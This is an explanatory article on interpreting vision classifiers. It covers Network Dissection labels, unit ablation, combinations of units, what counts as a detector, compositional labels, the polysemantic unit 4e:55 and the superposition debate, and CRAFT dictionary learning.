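A label does not show whether the classifier uses the unit in its decisions. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by forcing chosen units to output zero and measuring how well the network could then tell one type of scene from all the others. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task.

For "ski resort", the four units whose individual removal reduced accuracy the most had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%. Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 left accuracy at 77.7%. The pattern held for all 365 types of scene. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units left an accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points.

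These results favour explanations through features because they suggest that about 20 units can account for most of a decision about one class. They are weaker evidence for the labels. The researchers chose the units by how much removing them hurt performance, so the experiment shows that the snow unit matters for recognising ski resorts, but not that it matters because it detects snow. If the unit also responds to white walls or clouds, removing it removes those responses too. However, units that were important to many classes tended to have higher IoU scores.

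Removing the 20 units most important for ski resorts ruined the network's recognition of them but lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes an earlier finding that had seemed to conflict with this result, in which removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. Both findings can hold because overall accuracy is an average over hundreds of classes and changes little when the network fails on one.

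Zhou and colleagues also used the labels to explain individual decisions. They trained a classifier of human activities whose score was a weighted sum of ResNet's unit activations, then listed the labels of the units that contributed most. For a photograph that it correctly classified as "gardening", the labels were person, arm, plate and potted plant. "Plate" is an odd reason to recognise gardening, and the unit's name may not fit that photograph. The classifier mistook another gardening photograph for "cutting vegetables", and one of the main contributions came from a table unit that was active on the ground. This helps diagnose the mistake, but only if we know what the unit usually detects.

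### From a concept to its units

Network Dissection always gives a concept's best unit less credit than it might deserve as part of a group. If ten units each detect some kinds of dog, none may match "dog" well even though together they match it perfectly. Fong and Vedaldi therefore kept the threshold from Network Dissection but let all the units in a layer vote on each pixel:

M = σ(Σ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ])

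The bracket is 1 if unit k is above its threshold at that pixel and 0 otherwise. Each concept has its own weights wₖ, which training adjusts until the predicted pixels resemble the concept's mask. The function σ converts the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1, and the pixel counts as part of the concept if this number is above ½, meaning the sum is positive. For example, if three units have weights of 2, 1 and −1.5, a pixel where only the first and third are active has a sum of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and counts. If only the second and third are active, the sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the pixel does not count.

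Using a single unit is the special case in which all the other weights are zero, so one unit can be compared directly with many. Fong and Vedaldi made this comparison on 682 concepts that have pixel masks. They also ran a simpler test on 1,189 concepts, using a weighted sum of the units' average activations to predict whether the concept was anywhere in the photograph.

The next table shows, for each of AlexNet's convolutional layers, the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

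| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting the concept in a photograph | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Across several networks trained with human labels, combinations of units scored roughly two to four times as high as single units at marking pixels. For networks trained without such labels, they scored five or six times as high.

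The table may overstate the case for single units. A combination can always match the best unit by setting the other weights to zero, so any worse result must come from how the weights were trained. Fong and Vedaldi traced most of these failures to concepts with very few example photographs or very small objects. In the last layer, 103 of the 133 concepts for which detection failed had at most 20 training examples.

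To find out how many units a concept needs, they kept only the units with the largest weights and trained new weights for these. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, detection stopped improving at about 15 units for scenes and by about 50 for most other categories. For marking a concept's pixels, results were best with 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. These are the points where average performance levelled off or peaked, so fewer units may be enough for most of the performance on a concept. Even so, an explanation that names one unit "dog" usually omits other units that carry information about dogs.

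Fong and Vedaldi also found that about 15% of the units in the first layer were each the best match for at least 20 concepts when the task was marking a concept's pixels, and for at least 30 when the task was detecting the concept. Many other units were not the best match for any concept.

As with the X-features, some of this sharing is unavoidable, because 682 concepts have to share the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, an average of 2.7 concepts per unit. A unit can also be the best available match for a concept and still match it poorly. The concepts that share a unit may be related. For example, unit 66 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer marked the bodies of sheep, horses and cows. It does not match any of the three animals one-to-one, but it may match "the torso of a grazing animal", which Broden has no label for.

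The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. From the third layer onwards, a unit's weight in the combination was significantly correlated with its own IoU for about 80% of the concepts. The units that Network Dissection would label "dog" are therefore usually among the most heavily weighted in the combination for "dog", though labelling them leaves out the other units that help represent the concept.

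Even an accurate combination doesn't prove that the classifier uses the concept. Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights themselves, using Broden's masks, and the network never computes the resulting sum. A layer may contain enough information to find every lamp, but later layers may not use it. Removing or changing the combination could test whether the classifier uses the concept. Methods that explain a decision directly in concepts start from similar sets of weights.

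### What counts as a detector

Calling a unit a detector suggests that it responds to most examples of its concept and to little else. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested whether units meet this standard in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, using the full range of activations, not only the strongest. They used 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly and examined over 5,000 units in its last three hidden layers. Their concepts were ImageNet classes, such as "Monarch butterfly".

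They compared several measures of selectivity:

- Precision is the share of the 60 most activating photographs that belong to one class. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if this was above 0.75.
- Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) is (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class and μ₂ its average on everything else. Averages of 48 and 2 give 46/50, or 0.92.
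- Recall at perfect precision is the share of the class that activates the unit more strongly than any photograph from another class.
- Informedness is recall plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is the share of other photographs that fall below the threshold. The researchers used whichever threshold made this highest.

One butterfly unit illustrates how much the answer depends on the measure.

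| Measure for unit 1199 in AlexNet's first fully connected layer | Value |
|---|---|
| Precision among the 60 strongest activations | 0.98 |
| CCMAS | 0.92 |
| Share of all Monarch butterflies among those 60 | 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Share of photographs above the best threshold that show something else | about 0.99 |

Monarch butterflies produced 59 of the unit's 60 strongest activations, but the photographs included 1,241 butterflies, and the unit was not active at all on 72 of them. No unit had a recall above 0.08 at perfect precision. Gale and colleagues concluded that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers. They also showed that CCMAS can be misleading by itself, because a unit that responds to a single photograph of a class and to nothing else gets a perfect CCMAS of 1.

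The 99% figure sounds worse than it is because Monarch butterflies made up only 0.17% of the photographs. Suppose a unit accepts 94% of the butterflies and wrongly accepts 12% of the other photographs, which gives an informedness of 0.82. It would accept about 1,170 butterflies and 86,000 other photographs, so nearly 99% of what it accepts would be wrong. But a photograph it accepts would be about eight times as likely to show a Monarch as one picked at random.

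The same arithmetic applies to a unit that Bau and colleagues presented as a success in 2020. Unit 150 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer responds to airplanes, although the network's training labels included only scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". A simple threshold on this unit separated airplanes from other ImageNet objects with a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of 85.6%. Airplanes account for two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so 100,000 photographs spread evenly across the classes would include 200 airplanes. If recall and specificity are both 85.6%, the threshold would pick out 171 of those airplanes and about 14,400 other things. Around 99% of the detections would be false despite the high balanced accuracy.

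Gale and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of definition. They suggest, as a reasonable minimum, that a unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold. Counted in pixels, this requires an IoU above one third, whereas Network Dissection's cut-off is 0.04. The best example on the project page of Bau and colleagues is a train unit with an IoU of 0.293. The conference slides of Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) show a unit for cobwebbed textures that reaches 0.327. Both fall below one third, although choosing a threshold separately for each unit might raise the scores.

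Gale and colleagues also retested units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus", using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them of buses. In VGG-16, the two units with the highest IoU for buses had 45 and 53 buses among their 100 strongest activations. In a third classifier, the ImageNet version of GoogLeNet, 25 units in one layer had the label. The one with the highest IoU had no buses among its 100 strongest activations, while another with a lower IoU had 58.

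This comparison is not entirely fair to Network Dissection. ImageNet gives each photograph a single class, so a unit's response to a bus in the background of a photograph labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm. Broden's pixel masks avoid this problem. But the two rankings of GoogLeNet's units still disagree too much to dismiss, because a label that holds in one collection of photographs and fails in another cannot be a fixed description of the unit.

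The other two studies support the main criticism, that the strongest activations are unrepresentative. When Zhou and colleagues loosened the threshold, more units got general labels such as colours. One unit responded to paintings and another to horses at the usual threshold, but "brown" was the best label for both at a looser one. Fong and Vedaldi found that the best single unit for "dog" had an IoU of zero on many photographs of dogs, often because the unit never exceeded its threshold.

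How a unit responds at moderate activations matters more for explaining decisions than the definition of a detector does, because moderate activations contribute to a weighted sum too. A unit labelled "horse" from the top 0.5% of its activations may contribute to thousands of decisions at levels where it responds mainly to brown. The label would then be wrong for many of those decisions, even though it fits the photographs used to choose it.

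### Labels made of several concepts

One response is to keep the units but give them more complicated labels. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, combined Broden's concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their label for one unit was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They calculated its IoU using a combined mask of every pixel that was water or river but not blue.

The 1,105 concepts can form more than a billion three-concept labels, too many to test one by one. Mu and Andreas used beam search, which starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each by one more concept in every possible way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a small ResNet trained on Places. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten.

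For unit 106, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, while a label with ten concepts reached 0.17. The longer label included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and similar places, and excluded football fields and railings, so the unit evidently responds to sports fields in general. If it had been labelled only "bullring", its contribution to a decision about a tennis court would have looked like a mistake.

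Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 88 of them had a meaningful label. The other 40 were polysemantic. The meaningful units fell into three groups:

- For 50 units, the concepts in the label were related in an obvious way, for example as kinds of tower.
- For 28 units, the concepts looked unrelated but the pictures had something in common. One label was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the unit responded to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
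- For 10 units, the label narrowed a concept down, as in water that is not blue.

The reply to Gale and colleagues only partly succeeds. IoU should rise somewhat when a search can choose from so many more labels, and an average of 0.099 is still far below one third. The labels also describe only the top 0.5% of activations, as in Network Dissection. And a formula that lists ten concepts helps a person find a name but does not supply one, so it is hard to use in an explanation until that person notices that the concepts are all sports fields, or that cradles and fire escapes both have rails.

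Some evidence suggests that the labels are useful despite this. The network was more accurate on photographs that activated units with a high IoU (correlation 0.31). Mu and Andreas also used the labels to choose image patches that changed the network's answer when pasted into a photograph, which would be difficult if the labels were unrelated to the computation.

Later work addressed two of the method's weaknesses. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided a unit's activations into several ranges and searched for a label for each. A unit could then have one label for strong activations and another for moderate ones, which comes closer to what we need to explain ordinary decisions. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that beam search can miss the best label,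 because a concept that scores poorly alone may be part of a combination that scores well. It develops a search guaranteed to find the best label.

### Automated labelling in 2025 and 2026

The counts above describe units in AlexNet, VGG-16 and the early ResNets, which are now old networks. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the older labelling methods, Network Dissection and compositional labels, require image collections with pixel masks and apply mainly to convolutional units. Newer methods have largely replaced the fixed vocabulary with models that connect images and language.

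*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) stays closest to the original procedure. It combines masks with AND, OR and AND NOT, but a model generates the masks for whatever concepts the user chooses. A user who sees the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" could add "vertical rails" and run the search again. The labels depend on how well the model outlines each concept, as they did in the 2020 version of Network Dissection.

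*Contrastive Semantic Projection* labels units without using masks. Vision-language models, which produce text from images, propose labels for a unit based on images that activate it and contrasting examples. A separate model, which measures how similar images and text are, helps to assign the labels, and a third scores them. Using different models for labelling and scoring reduces the risk that the same mistakes affect both steps, although models trained on similar data may share some. The experiments cover units from two ResNets and a medical case study on photographs of skin lesions.

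The methods also work on networks without convolutional units. *LINE*, which revised a unit's label from "pool table" to weightlifting, was applied to two vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. It needs no additional training and uses only one activation per unit for the whole picture. This makes it widely applicable, but it can't check where in the picture a unit responds, as Broden's masks allowed. That check helped to distinguish a concept from things that appear alongside it.

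With these methods, a label is also weaker evidence that a unit matches a concept. Network Dissection left a unit unlabelled if nothing in Broden passed the cut-off, so the number of labelled units was a rough measure of how well units matched concepts. *LINE* aims to describe every unit, and a language model can produce a plausible phrase for almost any set of pictures, so researchers can tell whether a unit matches a concept only by testing the phrase afterwards. Oikarinen and colleagues apply the same tests to single units, weighted combinations and the latents of sparse autoencoders, which lets researchers compare a unit's label with that of a learned direction.

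## The neuron that responds to cats and cars

A unit that looks polysemantic may turn out to have a single meaning. For example, Mu and Andreas noticed that the cradles, buses and fire escapes that activate one unit all have vertical rails.

The best-known polysemantic unit is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, usually written 4e:55. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In October 2026 Cammarata, one of those colleagues, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence. He now thinks the unit responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

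If he is right, someone who finds that 4e:55 contributed to a decision can say what the unit detected. Under the original interpretation, the unit's contribution has no single meaning, so an explanation that uses features has to start from something other than units.

### The case for unrelated meanings

Olah and colleagues used feature visualisation, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an artificial picture to increase one unit's activation. Whatever appears in the final picture should therefore help to activate the unit. For 4e:55, this produced the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. The researchers saw no subtle property shared by all of these.

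*What are polysemantic neurons* describes another way to test for a shared property. If a unit detected sleekness, for example, snakes and ferrets should activate it, not just cats and cars. Researchers who ran experiments like this on similar units found that only cats and cars activated them.

Olah and colleagues call a unit multifaceted if it responds to several different things, and polysemantic only if those things are unrelated. For example, InceptionV1 has units for dog heads facing left and others for dog heads facing right, and a later unit responds to both. That later unit is multifaceted but not polysemantic. The dispute about 4e:55 is over whether cat faces and car fronts are unrelated.

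Polysemantic units also make it hard to trace a decision back through the network. Two units in neighbouring layers share a single connection. If each unit has five unrelated meanings, that connection stands for 25 possible links between meanings, and its weight doesn't show which of them matter.

Olah and colleagues found a possible reason for such units elsewhere in InceptionV1. Layer 4c contains the car unit described earlier, which favours windows above wheels. They expected a similar unit in the next layer, but the car signal instead spread over several units that seemed mainly to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so it did not mix them because it couldn't tell them apart. They proposed that this mixing, which they called superposition, frees units for other tasks, and that a later layer can still recover each feature as long as cars and dogs rarely appear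 together.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a network has to represent three features, for cats, cars and dogs, in a layer with only two units. It can store each feature as a direction, which here means a fixed pattern of activations across both units. The units can output negative numbers, which keeps the example small.

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| car | −0.87 | 0.5 |
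| dog | 0 | −1 |

These three patterns, drawn as arrows, are 120 degrees apart, as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. Unit 2 responds equally to cats and cars, so anyone who looked only at this unit would call it polysemantic.

The next layer can recover a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by the feature's number for that unit in the table and adding the products. For a picture of a cat, the cat reading is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1. The car reading is −0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about −0.5, and the dog reading is also −0.5. If the next layer turns negative totals into zero, as most classifiers do, this leaves the correct readings of 1 for cat and 0 for car and dog.

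The readings are wrong when several features are present, because the features' patterns add up. Each reading then equals the feature's own strength minus half the combined strength of the other two. Researchers call this effect interference.

| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Dog reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
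| Cat at strength 3, dog at strength 1 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat, car and dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row the dog disappears, and in the last row everything does. Such errors are tolerable only if they are rare. If each feature is present in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, about 2% of cat pictures also contain a car or a dog, and the cat reading is exact in the other 98%. If each feature were present in half of all pictures, 75% of cat pictures would have interference. In a convolutional network, a cat on the left of a photograph and a car on the right mostly don't interfere, because they activate the units at different positions.

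Olah and colleagues point out that a layer with n units can hold only n perpendicular directions, which don't interfere with each other, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In a layer of 1,000 units, two random directions typically interfere by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the example. A network could therefore store many more features than it has units if only a few are active at once.

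The readings depend only on the angles between the arrows. If we turn all three arrows clockwise by 30 degrees, unit 2 still responds to cars but no longer to cats, and a later layer with suitably adjusted weights recovers the same three features. When a network stores features like this, training doesn't favor lining them up with single units, and knowing which concepts share a unit tells us little about how the network works. Researchers would first have to find the right directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders split some polysemantic units in InceptionV1's early layers into features with more consistent meanings.

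However, a polysemantic unit does not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, the features are perpendicular but don't line up with the units. If cats have the pattern (0.6, 0.8) and cars have (−0.8, 0.6), the second unit responds to both, yet the two features don't interfere and the layer stores no more features than it has units.

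Superposition also cannot have turned all the units in real classifiers into arbitrary mixtures. Bau and colleagues removed most of AlexNet's concept detectors by applying a random rotation, which would not have happened if its units had been like that. Olah and colleagues also thought that the typical unit was understandable. They used superposition to explain the exceptions, so it mattered that 4e:55 and the car signal really were exceptions.

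### A V shape and a face to the camera

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents his essay as a working hypothesis. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, describes how he re-examined 4e:55. He limited feature visualisation to patterns of activation that real photographs produce. He also examined which pictures push the unit's total below zero, which are easy to overlook because the unit then outputs zero.

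Pointed fox faces, flames, the tapering fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat all activated the unit. Round faces, balls and wheels lowered its activation. The foxes add little evidence that the unit responds to shape, because a fox looks much like a cat, but flames and jets of water have only their shape in common with cats and cars.

Cammarata attributes the earlier mistake to shortcuts in feature visualisation. ImageNet contains many photographs of cats and dogs, and a procedure that can add anything to a picture tends to add whiskers and fur even if the unit mainly responds to a shape. This is plausible, but if the fur raises the activation, then the unit is sensitive to fur as well as to the shape, at least in artificial pictures. The restriction to realistic activations avoids this problem only if the unit barely responds to fur in real photographs.

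His second correction, which matters more for superposition, concerns the car signal that seemed to spread over dog units. Leiphone reports that his team used automated agents to trace the signal and cut connections one at a time. They concluded that the supposed dog units respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera. Dogs dominated the artificial pictures because ImageNet has far more dogs than cars.

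Superposition requires a later layer to recover the car from the mixture, as in the example with two units. Cammarata found that nothing in the network reads that combination of units, so there was no hidden car feature. He adds that he and Olah showed no other circuit of this kind, and that he knows of no other published example.

Even so, the signal from these units reaches later units that recognise cars. A defender of superposition could take this as the recovery that Cammarata says is missing. Cammarata interprets the signal as carrying only the information that something faces the camera, which is useful for recognising both cars and dogs. Cutting the connections to the later units could distinguish these possibilities. If the signal means "facing the camera", cutting them should make cars harder to recognise from the front but have little effect from the side. If it means "car", recognition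 should get worse from both angles.

### How a unit acquires several meanings

Cammarata doesn't think that every unit has a single meaning. He attributes most of the exceptions to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a unit that responds to one thing gradually starts responding to others that resemble it. In Leiphone's example, a unit first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Each step is understandable, but rapeseed and broccoli seem an odd pair if you see only the result.

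This changes what we can learn about training from the unit, but it doesn't necessarily make the unit easier to use in an explanation. The unit's history can help a person recognise its possible meanings, but it doesn't show which of them applied in a given photograph. Leiphone makes the related point that "clean" in the essay's title refers to an organisation that people can follow, not to a separate job for each unit.

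The V-shape unit is easier to use because "V shape" covers all of its main responses. People understand this geometric concept but would rarely mention it when asked why a photograph shows a cat. The unit doesn't match the concept of a cat or a car, so it would be wrong to explain a decision by saying that the unit detected a cat's face. An explanation in the network's own concepts could therefore differ from one in the concepts people normally use, even when every unit has a clear meaning.

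### Messy late layers and retrained networks

The last layer of InceptionV1 seemed to be full of mixtures like 4e:55, and early researchers found almost no interpretable units there. Cammarata blames the network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. He thinks design problems made the late layers overflow, and crude visualisation tools made the result look worse than it was. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same photographs, but with improvements engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. He then found 99–100% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret.

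This result undermines one argument for superposition, that a network of this size must mix unrelated features because it has too few units. If a network with as many units can learn from the same photographs without mixing them, a shortage of units cannot be the whole explanation. But the retrained network is a different network, so its clean units don't show what the messy units in the original were doing. To examine this, Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, which again produced messy late layers. He followed the least understandable units through training and found that they had gradually come to respond to neighbouring features.

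The figure of 99–100% also depends on what counts as easy to interpret. A person may easily see what a unit responds to even if the unit misses many examples or has false alarms, as Gale and colleagues found for the butterfly unit. The percentage therefore can't be compared directly with counts based on IoU or F1. Cammarata himself notes that, in language models, the share of units that respond to only one thing changes as one looks at weaker activations. The same problem arose with the unit labelled "horse", which responded mainly to brown at moderate activations.

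### One car unit or many

Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found their units broadly understandable at every size. The units were more specialized in larger networks. A small network had one unit for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate units for specific kinds.

Whether a unit matches a concept therefore depends on the size of the network. Suppose there are five kinds of car, all equally common. A small network has one unit that responds to all cars and nothing else, so its F1 for "car" is 1. A large network has five units, each of which responds to every car of one kind and nothing else. Each unit has a precision of 1 for "car" but a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. If "car" were the only label available, the large network would seem to match human concepts much less well, even though each of its units has a precise meaning.

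This may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues found several units in ResNet for the same object. Some of those units may have responded to different kinds or views of the object that Broden didn't label separately.

Units narrower than a concept are easier to use in explaining a decision than units broader than it. If the five car units feed directly into a class score, we can add up their contributions to get the contribution of "car". In the small network, we can't divide the single unit's contribution to find out whether it came from a taxi or a sports car. So larger networks may be better suited to explanations through features, even if their units score worse against a fixed list of everyday concepts. But someone has to decide which units belong together.

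In a more extreme test of what happens when a layer is much too small, Cammarata reduced layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and trained the network from scratch. According to Leiphone, all ten units were understandable and covered a wider range of patterns. One unit for curves and rings replaced ten units that had each detected curves at a different angle, and two units for circles replaced a larger variety. Under superposition, one would expect each unit to respond to unrelated patterns.

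This test is easier for Cammarata's hypothesis to pass because it uses an early layer. Early layers detect lines, curves and textures, and many combinations of these look natural. Coherent units would be more surprising in a late layer shrunk this much, where the features include dogs and cars. Coherent units would count against superposition only if the small network kept its features, because a network that drops most of them doesn't have to pack them together.

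Leiphone also reports that when Cammarata applied sparse autoencoders, the features they learned responded several times more broadly than the original units. If this holds generally, learning new directions can make features less specific. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, however, the learned features were more specific than some of the units they came from. Both results could be right, since a sparse autoencoder might produce features that are more specific than the worst units but less specific than the best ones. Researchers could learn more by asking people to compare units with learned features without telling them which is which.

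### Reactions to the essay

The essay drew enthusiastic reactions, including from a researcher who called it a major moment in scientific history. MIT Technology Review also collected objections in its article "We were looking at it wrong", which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives outsiders an unrealistic view of the field. He estimated that people can so far explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

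Potts's objection partly depends on how much weight one gives a working hypothesis. The retraining results are more than a hunch, but claiming that they apply to neural networks in general goes well beyond the evidence. Hilton's figure describes how much of a model researchers understand, not whether its individual units have a clear meaning. A person could correctly name every unit and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce a decision. Cammarata accepts part of this criticism. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of units matter is still an open question.

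Most of the newer evidence comes from language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, removed the weakest 92.2% of activations among the specialised units of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They found that most units had one dominant function, although some were polysemantic. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended Goodfire's removal test to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a greater number, rising from about 14,000 per word or word fragment in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest, far too many to list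 in an explanation. These results don't settle the case for vision, partly because language models may pack concepts together outside these units. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, a shared channel that carries information between layers, but not in the units these studies examined. InceptionV1 has no such channel, so any packing would have to happen in its units.

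### Testing the two interpretations

The simplest test for 4e:55 is to show it pictures in which the V shape and the objects come apart.

| Picture | If the unit detects cats and cars | If the unit detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Paper aeroplane | Inactive | Active |
| V-shaped jet of water | Inactive | Active |
| Flat-fronted van | Active | Inactive |
| Round-faced cat | Active | Inactive |
| Cat legs that form no V | Active | Inactive |

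The flames and water jets in Cammarata's evidence support the V-shape interpretation, as do the round faces that push the unit's total below zero. This evidence seems to contradict earlier reports that only cats and cars activate such units, but the two findings may concern different levels of activation. The unit might respond moderately to any V shape and much more strongly to one with whiskers or headlights. Pictures chosen for the highest activations would then show only cats and cars. To settle this, researchers would need to measure how much of the unit's total effect on the class scores comes from photographs that contain neither. If the share is small, "V shape" poorly describes the unit's role in most of the decisions it affects.

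Olah and colleagues used stricter tests for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Besides looking at artificial pictures and real photographs, they drew curves with different angles and backgrounds and rotated photographs to see where each unit stopped responding. They also examined the units' input weights and checked that later units used the output to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes. Finally, they set weights by hand to build their own curve detectors, which behaved much like the originals. If 4e:55 is a V detector, a copy built from earlier units for lines and corners, with none that respond to fur, eyes or wheels, should be active on the same photographs as the original.

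One could test superposition in general by looking at which features share a unit when a network has too few units to give each feature its own. Under recursive generalisation, similar features would tend to share a unit, whereas under superposition it would be features that rarely occur in the same place, whether or not they are similar. The curves in the squeezed layer fit both explanations, because curves at different angles look alike and rarely occur in the same place. Dogs and cars would be more informative, because they rarely occur in the same place but have little in common. If small networks regularly put such pairs in the same unit, and later layers separate them again, that would be strong evidence for superposition.

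## 481 people compare neurons with learned directions

In a study published in 2026, Colin and colleagues tested whether learned directions have clearer meanings than single units. They showed 481 people one or the other from two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. People understood the learned directions better, by 4 to 9 percentage points. An earlier version of the study appeared as *Local vs distributed representations* (2024).

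### A choice between two photographs

Each trial tested one feature, either a unit or a learned direction. On the right of the screen, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and on the left, nine that barely activate it. Between them were two new photographs, one of each kind. Participants picked the one that shared visual elements with the nine on the right. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Colin and colleagues call the share of correct choices visual coherence and treat it as a rough indicator of how easy the feature is to interpret.

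The task comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), in which Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the artificial pictures produced by feature visualisation help people predict what activates a unit. The units came from InceptionV1, the network that contains 4e:55. People chose correctly 82% of the time with artificial pictures and 92% of the time with real photographs. Only ten people took part, but in a second experiment 23 others also did better with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople.

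Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best performance people could achieve, so they chose both new photographs from the extremes of the unit's range. Even so, they were often surprised that participants got difficult units right, and they could not explain how participants did it.

One possible reason is that a unit can score well on this test without having a single meaning. Suppose five of the nine examples show cats, four show cars, and the contrasting photographs show landscapes. If the two new photographs show a cat and a lake, the choice is easy. The test may therefore make polysemantic units look easier to interpret than they are.

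### How CRAFT learns a dictionary

Colin and colleagues learned their directions with CRAFT, a method introduced by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*. It starts with a table of activations, A, which has a row for each picture and a column for each unit. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ ZDᵀ

D is the dictionary. Each of its columns is a direction, with one weight per unit. Z contains the strength of each direction in each picture, and the ᵀ means that D's rows and columns swap for the multiplication. The procedure looks for the nonnegative Z and D that minimize the squared error in rebuilding A.

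With 300 pictures, 1,024 units and ten directions, A has 307,200 numbers, while Z and D together have 13,240. The directions therefore have to capture patterns that recur across many pictures.

Here is a small dictionary with two directions and three units:

| Direction | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| car grille | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A picture of a cat in which "fur" has a strength of 3 gives the activations 6, 3 and 0. If the cat is sitting on a car and "car grille" has a strength of 1, the activations are 6, 4 and 3. Unit 2 responds to both fur and grilles, but the two directions distinguish them.

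This separation helps explain a decision. Suppose the three units feed directly into a class score with weights of 1, 2 and 1. The cat on the car then scores 6 + 8 + 3 = 17. Unit 2's contribution of 8 has no single meaning, because 6 of it comes from fur and 2 from the grille. With directions, the score divides into 12 from fur and 5 from the grille. In a real network, some of the score would be left over because the dictionary rebuilds the activations only approximately.

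Banning negative numbers helps make the directions simple. Contributions can only add up, so one direction can't cancel part of another. If a unit outputs zero for a picture, every direction present in that picture must have zero weight on that unit, or the rebuilt activation would be too high. Most classifiers turn negative totals into zero, so their activations contain many zeros, which push the dictionary towards directions that use few units.

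However, the solution is usually not unique. The procedure alternates between improving Z with D fixed and improving D with Z fixed, and stops when neither step helps. Different starting points can lead to different directions, so a direction found this way is not necessarily one the network uses.

Fel and colleagues originally applied the method to random crops of every picture that a network assigned to one class, correctly or not. If a direction seemed to mix several concepts, they took the 10% of crops in which it was strongest and learned a new dictionary from those crops' activations in an earlier layer, where the concepts might still be separate.

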